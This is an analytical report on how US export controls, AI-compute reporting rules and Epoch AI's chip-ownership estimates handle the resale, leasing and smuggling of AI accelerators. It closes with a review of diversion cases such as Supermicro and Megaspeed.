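A borrower's export violations can also restrict the lender. The general prohibition covers financing, buying and storing as well as selling. If the lender discovers that the borrower obtained the servers illegally, it generally needs BIS's permission to sell them. In May, BIS (2026) issued guidance telling "bona fide" data-centre operators whose activities were otherwise lawful that they did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out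 that BIS did not define "bona fide operators". A bank that has just seized a data centre's servers would have to determine whether it counts as one.

In the last case, a guarantor like the Danish trader EPOKA buys servers in the United States at the promised price and ships them to Denmark to refurbish. This export needs no licence for an ordinary buyer. The guarantor or its US supplier submits the electronic export filing, which names the guarantor as the recipient.

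When the guarantor later sells the servers abroad, the sale is a re-export. A sale to Poland would need no US licence and no filing, so the last address in the US government's records would be a warehouse in Denmark. A sale to Brazil would now need a licence. If the guarantor had agreed on the Brazilian sale before the servers left the United States, the regulations would treat the shipment as an export to Brazil from the start, regardless of any work done on the servers in the workshop along the way.

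| Sale | Legal event | What the seller must check | What an authority learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lessor to US broker | None | Any sign that the broker will break the export rules | Nothing, unless the broker exports |
| Lessor in Malaysia to buyer in Singapore | Re-export | Who owns the buyer, and who will use the chips, including remotely | BIS receives a licence application, or a report if the buyer's parent is American |
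| Lender's auction in the US | None, or an export if the winner ships abroad | Who the winner is and where the chips are going | Nothing, or an export filing; a bankruptcy court may learn the buyer's name |
| Guarantor ships chips from the US to Denmark and resells them | Export, then usually re-export | The recipient and use at each stage | The first shipment appears in an export filing; the second leaves a US record only if it needs a licence |

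The third step is false as a claim about legal duties, because all four sellers remain under US export law. As a claim about information, it is true for the US broker, at least until the broker exports, and for the guarantor's sale to Poland. The sale from Malaysia to Singapore is the clearest exception, and became one less than three weeks ago.

These results also assume that everyone obeys the law. A dishonest seller in Malaysia would not apply for a licence, and BIS would not automatically learn that the servers had gone.

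### H200s sold to China

BIS follows chips beyond the first sale most closely when it licenses them for export to China. Under the January 2026 rule, it reviews some applications case by case that it would previously have presumed to refuse. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

To qualify, the exporter must describe how the Chinese recipient will screen its customers and secure the building. The exporter must also list any customers from China and seven other places that will use the chips remotely, and confirm that no military user will have access. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. Total exports of a product to China cannot exceed half of what US customers have received, measured by computing performance.

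The published conditions do not include a clause on resale. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes licences that "restrict resale or re-export" and require the recipient to document later users. Both accounts could be right, since BIS can attach unpublished conditions to an individual licence.

The general rules restrict resale anyway. If Tencent sold its H200s to another Chinese company, the sale would be an in-country transfer and would need a new licence. BIS kept its presumption of denial for in-country transfers and re-exports, so the easier policy helps only the first buyer. A financing company that leased H200s to a Chinese user could not count on finding another lessee in China when the lease ended.

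The easier policy also does little for dealers in used chips. Goldstein, Sandberg-Zakian and colleagues (2026) stress that it covers only exports from the United States in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*. A used H200 in Frankfurt would not qualify unless someone first brought it to the United States. It could face a 25% duty on entry, which ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* discusses for newly made chips.

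The A100s on eBay would be exported from the United States, as required, and they are slow enough to qualify. But the seller would have to tell BIS how many A100s had gone to US customers since the model first went on sale, and show that exports to China were no more than half that number. An equipment dealer would have to get those figures from Nvidia, so a US dealer probably cannot use this legal route to China.

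By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to congressional committee figures reported in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). But The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* put the first deliveries at only about 10,000 chips each to ByteDance and Tencent, after eight months in which hardly any had arrived.

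For those 20,000 or so chips, BIS should have the buyer's name, a description of the site's security and a list of any remote users in the countries that concern it. It has no comparable information for an H100 in Poland. Even where BIS should have these details, it is hard to check whether they stay accurate. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that Chinese buyers can redirect chips after import and hide the real users behind shell companies.

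Even an honest buyer could make the record out of date by moving its chips. The Next Web reported that Beijing wanted the H200s kept in Hong Kong, which US export law treats as part of China. If Tencent later moved its own chips to Shenzhen and used them for the same work, the move would probably not count as a re-export or an in-country transfer. It would need BIS's approval only if the licence tied the chips to a particular site.

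### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent it in another country, so that only the results cross the border. Until November 2026, US rules largely did not restrict this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations. BIS repeated that view in 2014.

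BIS (2026) presented its November rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or the other embargoed countries. The threshold equals about 2,400 A100s, 760 H100s or 330 B200s. The A100s on eBay would come to about four times that amount. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

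According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked to work as one, so an operator can't stay below it just by dividing a Chinese customer's work between two connected buildings. The rule also covers US chips built into foreign-made equipment, so moving used modules to other boards does not exempt them.

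Most importantly for leasing, the rule can require a licence to re-lease a server that has already been exported, even if the server doesn't move. If a data centre later starts providing this much computing to Chinese companies, "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" must get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if the party holding the chips had no part in the original sale.

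Suppose a lessor has 100 eight-GPU H100 servers in a data centre abroad. Their 800 chips have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, slightly above the threshold. When the first lease ends, the lessor hands the installed servers to a new tenant.

| New tenant | Servers in Japan | Servers in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| A local company, for its own work | No licence | Licence |
| A US-owned company, for its own work | No licence | No licence, but the lessor must report it |
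| A subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence | Licence |
| A local cloud company that rents all 800 chips to a Chinese AI developer | Licence | Licence |
| A local cloud company that rents 400 chips to a Chinese AI developer | No licence, unless other computing it supplies takes the total over the threshold | Licence |

The Malaysian column assumes that the new tenant takes control of the servers and so becomes their user in the legal sense. If the lessor runs the servers and sells computing time, it may remain the user, and a new cloud customer would not normally count as a transfer. Under the older BIS opinions, that customer would have made no difference under export law, but a Chinese customer who rents enough now does. The line between leasing out a server and renting out access to it is not always clear, particularly when one customer has a whole machine to itself for three years.

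In Japan, BIS learns of a new tenant only when the lease needs a licence. A lessor there could change tenants every year without reporting it, if none of them was Chinese-owned or served Chinese companies on a large scale. In Malaysia, BIS should learn of every new tenant that takes over the servers.

Under the rule, data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about whether earlier arrangements were lawful are open to challenge. The dispute matters to anyone buying used chips from such a data centre, because a past violation could make the chips unlawful to buy or resell. A careful buyer might want to know who rented the chips as well as who owned them.

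### When the lessor keeps title

Pinsent Masons recommended that a lease specify who is responsible for export compliance and how the parties should handle end-user certificates, in which a buyer states who will use the goods and where.

The regulations put most duties on whoever carries out the export, re-export or transfer, and holding title matters less. If a neocloud moves leased servers from Frankfurt to Singapore without telling anyone, the neocloud has made the re-export and should have obtained the licence. The financing company has broken the rules only if it helped or kept financing the servers with knowledge of what had happened. "Knowledge" includes wilful avoidance, so a lessor that never asks where its servers are is taking a risk.

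When the lease ends, the duty to check the next user and obtain any licence can shift to the lessor, because the lessor now chooses that user. A certificate that the neocloud signed three years earlier doesn't help, because it names a company that no longer has the servers. If the lessor hires an agent to find a tenant or buyer, it can pay the agent to do the checks, but it will still want to see the results.

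Responsibility is hardest to assign when the user changes its customers mid-lease. Suppose a neocloud in Japan leases 800 H100s and uses them for a Japanese company. A year later it rents them all to a Chinese AI developer. The neocloud made the change, so it is the obvious party to apply for a licence. But BIS's wording also mentions "the owner", which could mean the owner of the data centre, the owner of the chips, or both.

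A financing company can reasonably argue that it made no transfer and knew nothing. That argument is weaker if its lease entitles it to regular reports on the neocloud's customers, which a cautious lender might demand to judge whether the rent will be paid. Once it had those reports, the company could hardly deny knowing what was in them. Deliberately avoiding this information is no defence, and would leave the company knowing less about its own credit risk.

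Writing the duties into the lease is safer. The neocloud could promise not to move or sublet the servers without consent, and to report any Chinese-owned customer before that customer gets access. The lessor could reserve the right to inspect the site and to take the servers back if the neocloud breaks these promises. These terms would bind only the two parties, but they would give the lessor an up-to-date private record of where its chips were and who was using them.

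The lease should also specify where the neocloud returns the servers. A server returned in Japan can go to an ordinary Japanese buyer immediately, but one returned in Malaysia needs a licence before a local company can take it over. The lessor could instead ship it to Japan at its own expense, subject to Malaysia's rules. Lessors that set residual values before November 2026 may not have allowed for the shipping cost or the wait for a licence. A guarantor that promised to take back servers in Malaysia would now have the same problem.

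## Reporting rules and chip counts after a change of owner

A lessor that sells returned servers to an ordinary buyer in Japan does not report the sale under US export law. Anyone who wanted to know where the servers went would have to rely on another reporting rule or on researchers' estimates. Few governments have tried to make companies report the AI chips they own. The best-known attempt, in the United States, ended in January 2025 before officials had finished the permanent rules.

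### The abandoned US cluster rule

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, disclosing each cluster's location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department set its own limits, a cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits a second, and could together perform 10^20 operations a second. A separate duty covered developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations in total.

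BIS sent AI developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have required US companies to notify BIS every quarter if they had acquired a cluster above 10^20 operations a second or planned to within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS. The proposal raised the network speed used to define a cluster to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the requirement that the machines share a building. BIS thought at most 15 companies were above its thresholds for models and clusters.

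*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the White House notified Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). Congress has not passed a replacement.

If BIS had finalised the rule, the buyer of an intact cluster would have had to report it, but the seller would have had no clear duty to report the sale. The draft regulation covered acquiring and developing a cluster but did not mention disposing of one. A company that sold its only cluster could therefore have truthfully confirmed in each of the next seven quarters that it had no relevant activity. However, BIS wrote in its introduction to the draft that companies would report "additions, updates, or changes" to what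 they had already told it, and a sale is surely a change. The final rule would have had to clarify whether sellers must report.

Leasing would have created another gap. If a neocloud had returned a large cluster and the financing company had stored the servers in a warehouse, nobody would have had that cluster to report until a new user reconnected the machines. Unplugged servers have no network links, so they are not a cluster, whatever their combined speed.

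The proposal also applied only to US persons, a term that includes American companies' foreign branches. If an American company sold a cluster in Norway to a Norwegian company, the new owner would not have had to report it, even if the cluster stayed intact.

### How a threshold loses chips

Suppose a US neocloud has 120,000 H100s in one cluster. Each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster reaches 1.2 × 10^20. That is above the threshold of 10^20, and the neocloud has to report it. It then sells the chips in lots of 10,000 to twelve unrelated cloud companies. Each buyer's cluster reaches 10^19, a tenth of the threshold. The chips can do as much computing as before, but their new owners can legally leave them unreported.

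The exact threshold depends on the bit precision of the operations counted, which neither the order nor the proposal specified. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) rates Google's TPU v3 at 123 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 0.062 of an H100. That implies about 2,000 trillion for the H100, twice its 16-bit speed.

| How the neocloud sells 120,000 H100s | Each cluster, 16-bit | Each cluster, 8-bit | Above 10^20? |
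|---|---|---|---|
| In one piece | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.4 × 10^20 | Yes |
| Two lots of 60,000 | 6 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^20 | Only if 8-bit operations count |
| Twelve lots of 10,000 | 10^19 | 2 × 10^19 | No |

Used chips are especially likely to fall below a fixed threshold because older models are slower. Reaching 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision takes about 44,000 B200s or 320,000 A100s. The 9,600 A100s that a dealer listed on eBay in October would provide 3% of that threshold.

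Chips that drop out of the reports could reappear in them if one company bought all twelve lots and connected them, because they would again form a reportable cluster. Under the 2024 proposal, a US buyer would also have had to report a large enough training run, even if its cluster was too small to report. One of the twelve buyers could reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 290 days by running its 10,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed. A buyer that used its chips to run finished models, or rented them out in small amounts, would never have had to report anything.

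### Laws about models and developers

The main AI laws now in force concern models and the companies that develop them. Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 operations to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The 10,000-chip buyer would reach it in about 29 days. If the buyer planned to offer its model in Europe, the Commission would learn about the model and how much computing was used to train it, but not necessarily who had owned the chips before.

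EU energy law comes closer to covering hardware, since data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use and some other details every year. Epoch AI allows 1,472 watts for each installed H100, so about 340 H100s would reach that threshold. A regulator might notice that a data centre used more power after used servers arrived, but the reports do not list the servers or their owners.

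California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Buying used chips and renting them out does not make a company a developer under either law.

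Congress is considering three bills on advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a Commerce Department regulator to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The version introduced in July set stricter requirements for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

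| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, cluster duty | Revoked | A cluster |
| BIS proposal of September 2024 | Never finalised | A cluster or a large training run |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | A model |
| EU data-centre energy reporting | In force | A data centre |
| SB 53 | In force | A developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | A developer, with duties that depend on its size |
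| MONITOR Act | Bill | A model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | A developer |

Evaluators inside an AI company could easily ask where its chips were, but they would have less reason to ask about chips it had sold. A regulator of AI developers would also have no obvious authority over a small cloud company that bought the chips. Congress could still add a chip register, which would be a different kind of rule, to one of these bills.

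The third step of the argument, that tracking does not extend to the new owners, is therefore true of reporting rules. But most of these rules did not cover the chips' first owners either, so resale did not cause the gap. In the United States, a neocloud that buys 10,000 new H100s from a server maker does not have to report any more under these rules than one that buys the same number used.

### How Epoch estimates the world total

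With so little official reporting, outsiders depend on estimates such as Epoch AI's. To estimate the number of Nvidia chips, Epoch takes Nvidia's revenue from AI computing equipment, removes a few percent for software and cloud services, and splits the rest among chip models based on what Nvidia tells investors. It then divides each model's share by an estimated average price.

In the fiscal year to January 2025, Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion. If 97% of that came from hardware, 80% of the hardware revenue came from Hopper chips (the H100 and H200), and the average Hopper price was $28,200, Nvidia would have sold about 2.8 million Hoppers. Epoch's estimate for calendar year 2024 is about 2.7 million.

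Nvidia has provided one good check on this method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped four million Hoppers and three million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. That is close for an outside estimate, but at Epoch's usual rate of about 2.5 H100-equivalents per Blackwell, the 460,000 Blackwells it missed are equal to more than a million H100-equivalents.

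A resale normally brings Nvidia no revenue, so it adds nothing to this total. An exception could arise if Nvidia took chips back under a residual value guarantee, sold them again, and recorded the proceeds as ordinary computing revenue. Epoch's formula would then convert that revenue into new chips, even though it had already counted the same chips at their first sale.

Epoch's Nvidia count starts in 2022, so it doesn't include A100s sold in 2021 or any of the V100s that Cao and colleagues bought second-hand for their cluster. Reselling those chips therefore can't remove them from the total.

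### How Epoch assigns chips to owners

Epoch AI uses different evidence for different companies to work out who owns the chips, so the effect of a resale on its chip counts depends on who sells and who buys.

Epoch estimates what share of Nvidia's sales went to each of the largest cloud companies and Meta. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, which Epoch converts to about 21% of data-centre revenue. Epoch raised Meta's share for 2025 from 11% to about 13%, because the old share implied that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its fast-growing capital budget on Nvidia. It also adds 3–6% to these companies' chip counts to allow for discounts for big buyers. All of these are estimates of purchases from Nvidia, so a later resale doesn't change them.

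For CoreWeave, Epoch starts with GPU counts the company disclosed up to the end of 2024. CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of capacity that year, or 1,472 watts per GPU. For 2025 the company disclosed only its power capacity, so Epoch converts each increase into chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling around that time.

This method could detect a resale, but it could also miscount the seller's chips afterward. Suppose CoreWeave sells 10,000 H100s and runs about 7,100 B200s on the 14.7 megawatts the H100s had needed. Its total power capacity stays the same, so Epoch would still credit it with 10,000 H100s instead of the B200s, which are worth about 17,700 H100-equivalents. The world total would still include the B200s, because Nvidia earned revenue from them, but they would appear under "Other".

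Epoch estimates xAI's holdings from the capacity of its Colossus data centres, which came to about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It counts official sales to Chinese customers as another category and estimates smuggled chips separately, assuming that none of the smuggled chips had been wrongly credited to CoreWeave, xAI or the largest cloud companies.

Epoch calculates "Other" by subtracting the holdings of the owners it can estimate from the Nvidia total. If one neocloud in this group sells chips to another, the total for "Other" is still correct, but only because Epoch had not estimated either company's holdings separately.

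Epoch AI's newer tally of who uses computing power might show the effect of a resale if the buyer rented the chips to a leading developer. But the tally covers only five developers, so it would miss most small buyers and their customers.

### Retirement and failure

Epoch AI argues that leaving retired or broken chips in its world total makes little difference because sales have grown so quickly. It estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents have been sold, roughly half of them in 2025, so few of the chips in the total are old.

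The argument depends on continued rapid growth. Chips more than five years old make up only about 3% of all chips ever sold if sales double every year, but 40% if sales grow by 20% a year. A count that still includes scrapped chips could be close enough in 2026 but might be badly inflated in the 2030s.

The retirements that Epoch AI assumes in its ownership tally can also affect its estimates of newer chips. Retiring half of CoreWeave's 2022 fleet would have freed about five megawatts, so Epoch attributes 65 megawatts to new H100s instead of 60, which adds about 3,400 H100s to CoreWeave's total. If CoreWeave kept the old GPUs running, Epoch's H100 estimate is too high.

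Epoch assumes that CoreWeave retires no GPUs in 2026 because demand for older ones is strong. But strong demand is also a reason to sell them. According to Princeton CITP, Nvidia points to the secondary market when asked how long its chips last, since a chip that leaves one data centre may be used in another. Researchers therefore can't assume that chips have stopped running when their owner removes them.

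### Ten thousand chips in a ledger

Suppose there are 100,000 H100s in the world. A large cloud company owns 60,000, a neocloud owns 20,000, and unnamed companies own the rest. The cloud company then sells 10,000 to the neocloud. A researcher could record the sale in several ways, depending on the method.

| Entry in the ledger | Cloud company | Neocloud | Everyone else | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
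| Before the sale | 60,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Correct, after the sale | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Chips left with the old owner | 60,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Counted twice, "everyone else" found by subtraction | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Counted twice, owners added up | 60,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 |
| Wrongly retired, "everyone else" found by subtraction | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
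| Wrongly retired, deducted from the total | 50,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 90,000 |

If the researcher estimates both companies' holdings based on their purchases from Nvidia, the estimate gets the world total right but still counts 10,000 chips under the old owner.

The researcher can count resold chips twice by using sales figures for the cloud company and power capacity for the neocloud. The neocloud's capacity rises when it installs the used chips, but the cloud company's sales figure doesn't fall. With Epoch's method, the researcher would probably also mistake the used H100s for newer chips, because Nvidia is selling newer chips when the neocloud's capacity rises. If the researcher calculates the holdings of "everyone else" by subtracting the named companies' chips from the world total, as Epoch does, the total stays correct but the unnamed companies appear to own fewer chips than they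 do.

A researcher who adds up the owners' chips without making that subtraction will get the wrong total. In April, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a similar mistake. It had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice because it hadn't subtracted them from "Other", and this inflated the world total by about one million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The error did not involve a resale, and it was 100 times as large as the sale in the ledger.

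A false retirement happens when the researcher learns that the cloud company has removed the chips and assumes that it scrapped them. If the researcher keeps the same total, based on Nvidia's revenue, the chips move to "everyone else". That is wrong in this example, but would be right by accident if the buyer were one of the unnamed companies. If the researcher also deducts the chips from the total, it will be too low by 10,000 working H100s. Failing to deduct chips that really were scrapped makes the total too high.

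The argument's third step therefore holds for the ownership count when a large, named company sells its chips, because Epoch has no routine way to track them after the sale. The world total depends on how many chips Nvidia sold, not on who has them now, so resale distorts it mainly when someone mistakes the resale for scrapping or counts the chips again.

These errors also matter more for estimates of one company's chips than for the world total. Ten thousand H100s are 0.05% of Epoch's world total, far less than its margin of error, but they could be everything a small neocloud owns. If one in ten of the four million Hoppers sold outside China changed hands unnoticed, 400,000 could be listed under the wrong owner. That would be about 2% of the world total, but equal to nearly half of the 852,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch attributes to CoreWeave.

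Researchers can avoid some of these errors by counting clusters instead of sales. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses a database of individual systems and finds that the United States hosts about three-quarters of their total performance and China 15%. If a company buys one of these clusters and leaves it in place, a researcher only has to change the owner's name in the database. But if the seller splits it into twelve lots, the researcher has to find twelve smaller clusters, some perhaps in other countries. Even then, the researcher wouldn't know who uses each cluster, because many are available remotely through cloud services.

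## Evidence: were the diverted chips used or new?

In the cases of chip smuggling to China that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, most of the computing capacity was in new or nearly new chips, and none of the large cases began with a lessor or a used-equipment dealer. This suggests that resale was not a major route out of the tracked supply. But the evidence mostly ends in 2025, before many three-year leases of H100s had run out.

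### How Epoch estimates the total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) uses two methods to estimate how many chips smugglers moved to China. The first starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists accused people of diverting in 2024 and 2025. Epoch lowers this figure because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling.

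Epoch's estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators catch, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the chips in the largest case reached China, and between none and all of those in the second largest. Using the midpoints of these ranges gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents across all the cases. Multiplying by 80%, Epoch's median for the accuracy of such reports, reduces this to about 150,000. If investigators catch a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is four times that, or about 600,000. Epoch draws each uncertain number at random many times instead of using midpoints, and gets a median of about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

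The detection rate is close to a guess. Epoch based its median of 25% partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the 90% range as 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note. In the simplified version, a rate of 80% would imply a total of about 190,000, and a rate of 10% about 1.5 million.

The second method starts with vendors inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors, selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips each. For example, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 in total. Epoch thinks vendors and brokers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and buyers arrange the rest themselves, which would bring the total to about 146,000. For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range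 of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch blends the two results, giving more weight to the first because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. The estimate excludes chips in other countries that Chinese customers use remotely. Epoch added the estimate to its ownership data a day after publication, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026).

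Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended the estimate to 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same H100-equivalents as Epoch, whose comparison gives these medians and 90% ranges:

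| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk combined | | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement among the three estimates is limited evidence that they are accurate, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch took much of its second method from CNAS. None of the three separates used chips from new ones.

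### "Resale" and the age of the chips

Epoch's title uses "resale" to mean any sale of a smuggled chip inside China, including a transfer from a shell company to its parent. A B200 that goes from the factory to a front company and then to a buyer in Shenzhen counts as resold even if nobody has ever used it. The 700,000 is therefore not an estimate of second-hand chips.

The models involved are more informative. Epoch assumes that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were Hoppers and the rest A100s. For 2025 it assumes a roughly even split between Blackwells and H100s. Its median chip counts are 169,000 for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025, which gives this rough breakdown:

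| Generation | Chips | H100-equivalents | Greatest likely age when smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 29,000 | 9,000 | Four years |
| Hopper | 280,000 | 280,000 | Three years |
| Blackwell | 140,000 | 350,000 | About one year |

More than half of the smuggled capacity was therefore in Blackwells, which had not been on sale long enough for even a two-year lease to end. Only the very first H100s could have finished a three-year lease by late 2025. Some Hoppers may still have been secondhand, because an owner can sell early or go bankrupt. But if Epoch has the mix roughly right, chips returned from ordinary leases could have supplied only a small part of the total.

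The A100s are the most likely to have been used, but they provide little more than 1% of the capacity. CNAS assumed that A100s made up about a third of the chips smuggled in 2024, or some 45,000. Even then, they would provide only about 14% of the capacity CNAS estimated for the year, because it takes about three A100s to match an H100.

### The Supermicro case

Two cases account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list, or 89%. The larger, the Supermicro case, accounts for 141,000. Epoch reaches that figure by estimating that the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the indictment contained about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s.

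These servers were diverted immediately after their first sale. According to the indictment, the manufacturer sold them to a company outside China that could neither store nor use so many, and brokers sent most of them on to China. The servers were new, and no lease had ended or loan defaulted, so a guarantee of their value three years later would have made no difference.

The number of servers diverted is less certain than whether they were new or used. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers as having reached China, in April and May 2025. At Epoch's average conversion rate for the case, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's model therefore allows for a diverted total between $1.25 billion and the full $2.5 billion.

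After Epoch published its estimate, one defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Prosecutors also charged Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager, and Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers arrived or that the other two are guilty.

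In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The charges against manufacturers' employees again suggest that the hardware was new, though they don't prove it.

### The Megaspeed case

According to the press reports Epoch relies on, the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100-equivalents, assuming about 80% were B200s. The missing chips are not necessarily in China, so Epoch's model allows for anywhere from zero to 50,000 of them having gone there.

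Megaspeed appears to have bought its hardware directly from Nvidia and from Aivres, a server maker. An October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office cited a report that US officials had found export-controlled chips "still in boxes" at a Malaysian data centre. Those chips, at least, had never been used. Megaspeed could have installed some of the missing 50,000 chips before parting with them, which would make them used. Even so, most would have been less than about a year old, and they would have come from their first buyer rather than a lessor or dealer.

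Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted anything. The Department of Justice (2026) confirmed on 17 November that it was leading a criminal investigation but announced no charges. According to its statement, the Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Six days after the statement, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion and does not state that any took place.

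The blacklisting also affects the used market, because the seven companies now need a licence for anything subject to US export regulations, even an old V100. BIS will presume that it should refuse their applications. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, reportedly belongs to Alibaba, which denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips.

Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the authorities had questioned the company's former chief executive, Alice Huang, and released her because they had no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Malaysia is examining whether hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary later left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

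Megaspeed says its business is lawful. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. If the census found all 50,000, the total in Epoch's list would fall to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro would then account for 82% of that total, so the case that the diverted chips were new doesn't depend on what happened at Megaspeed.

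### The smaller cases

The other cases add up to about 28,000 H100-equivalents. Three concern American exporters and two concern companies in Singapore. The rest come from journalists' interviews with brokers and small sellers, some of whom gave only a first name.

| Case | Where the chips left lawful trade | H100-equivalents | New or used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | After the server maker's first sale | 141,000 | New |
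| Megaspeed | After delivery to a cloud company, if at all | 111,000 | New, or used only briefly |
| Aperia and Li Ming | After sale to companies in Singapore | 15,600 | Probably new |
| William, Mike and Leslie Zhou | Through brokers' orders | 9,200 | New in William's case, otherwise unknown |
| Hao Global, ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor | On export from the United States | 3,500 | Unknown |
| A Shenzhen merchant and a college student | Before small sales in China | 21 | Unknown |

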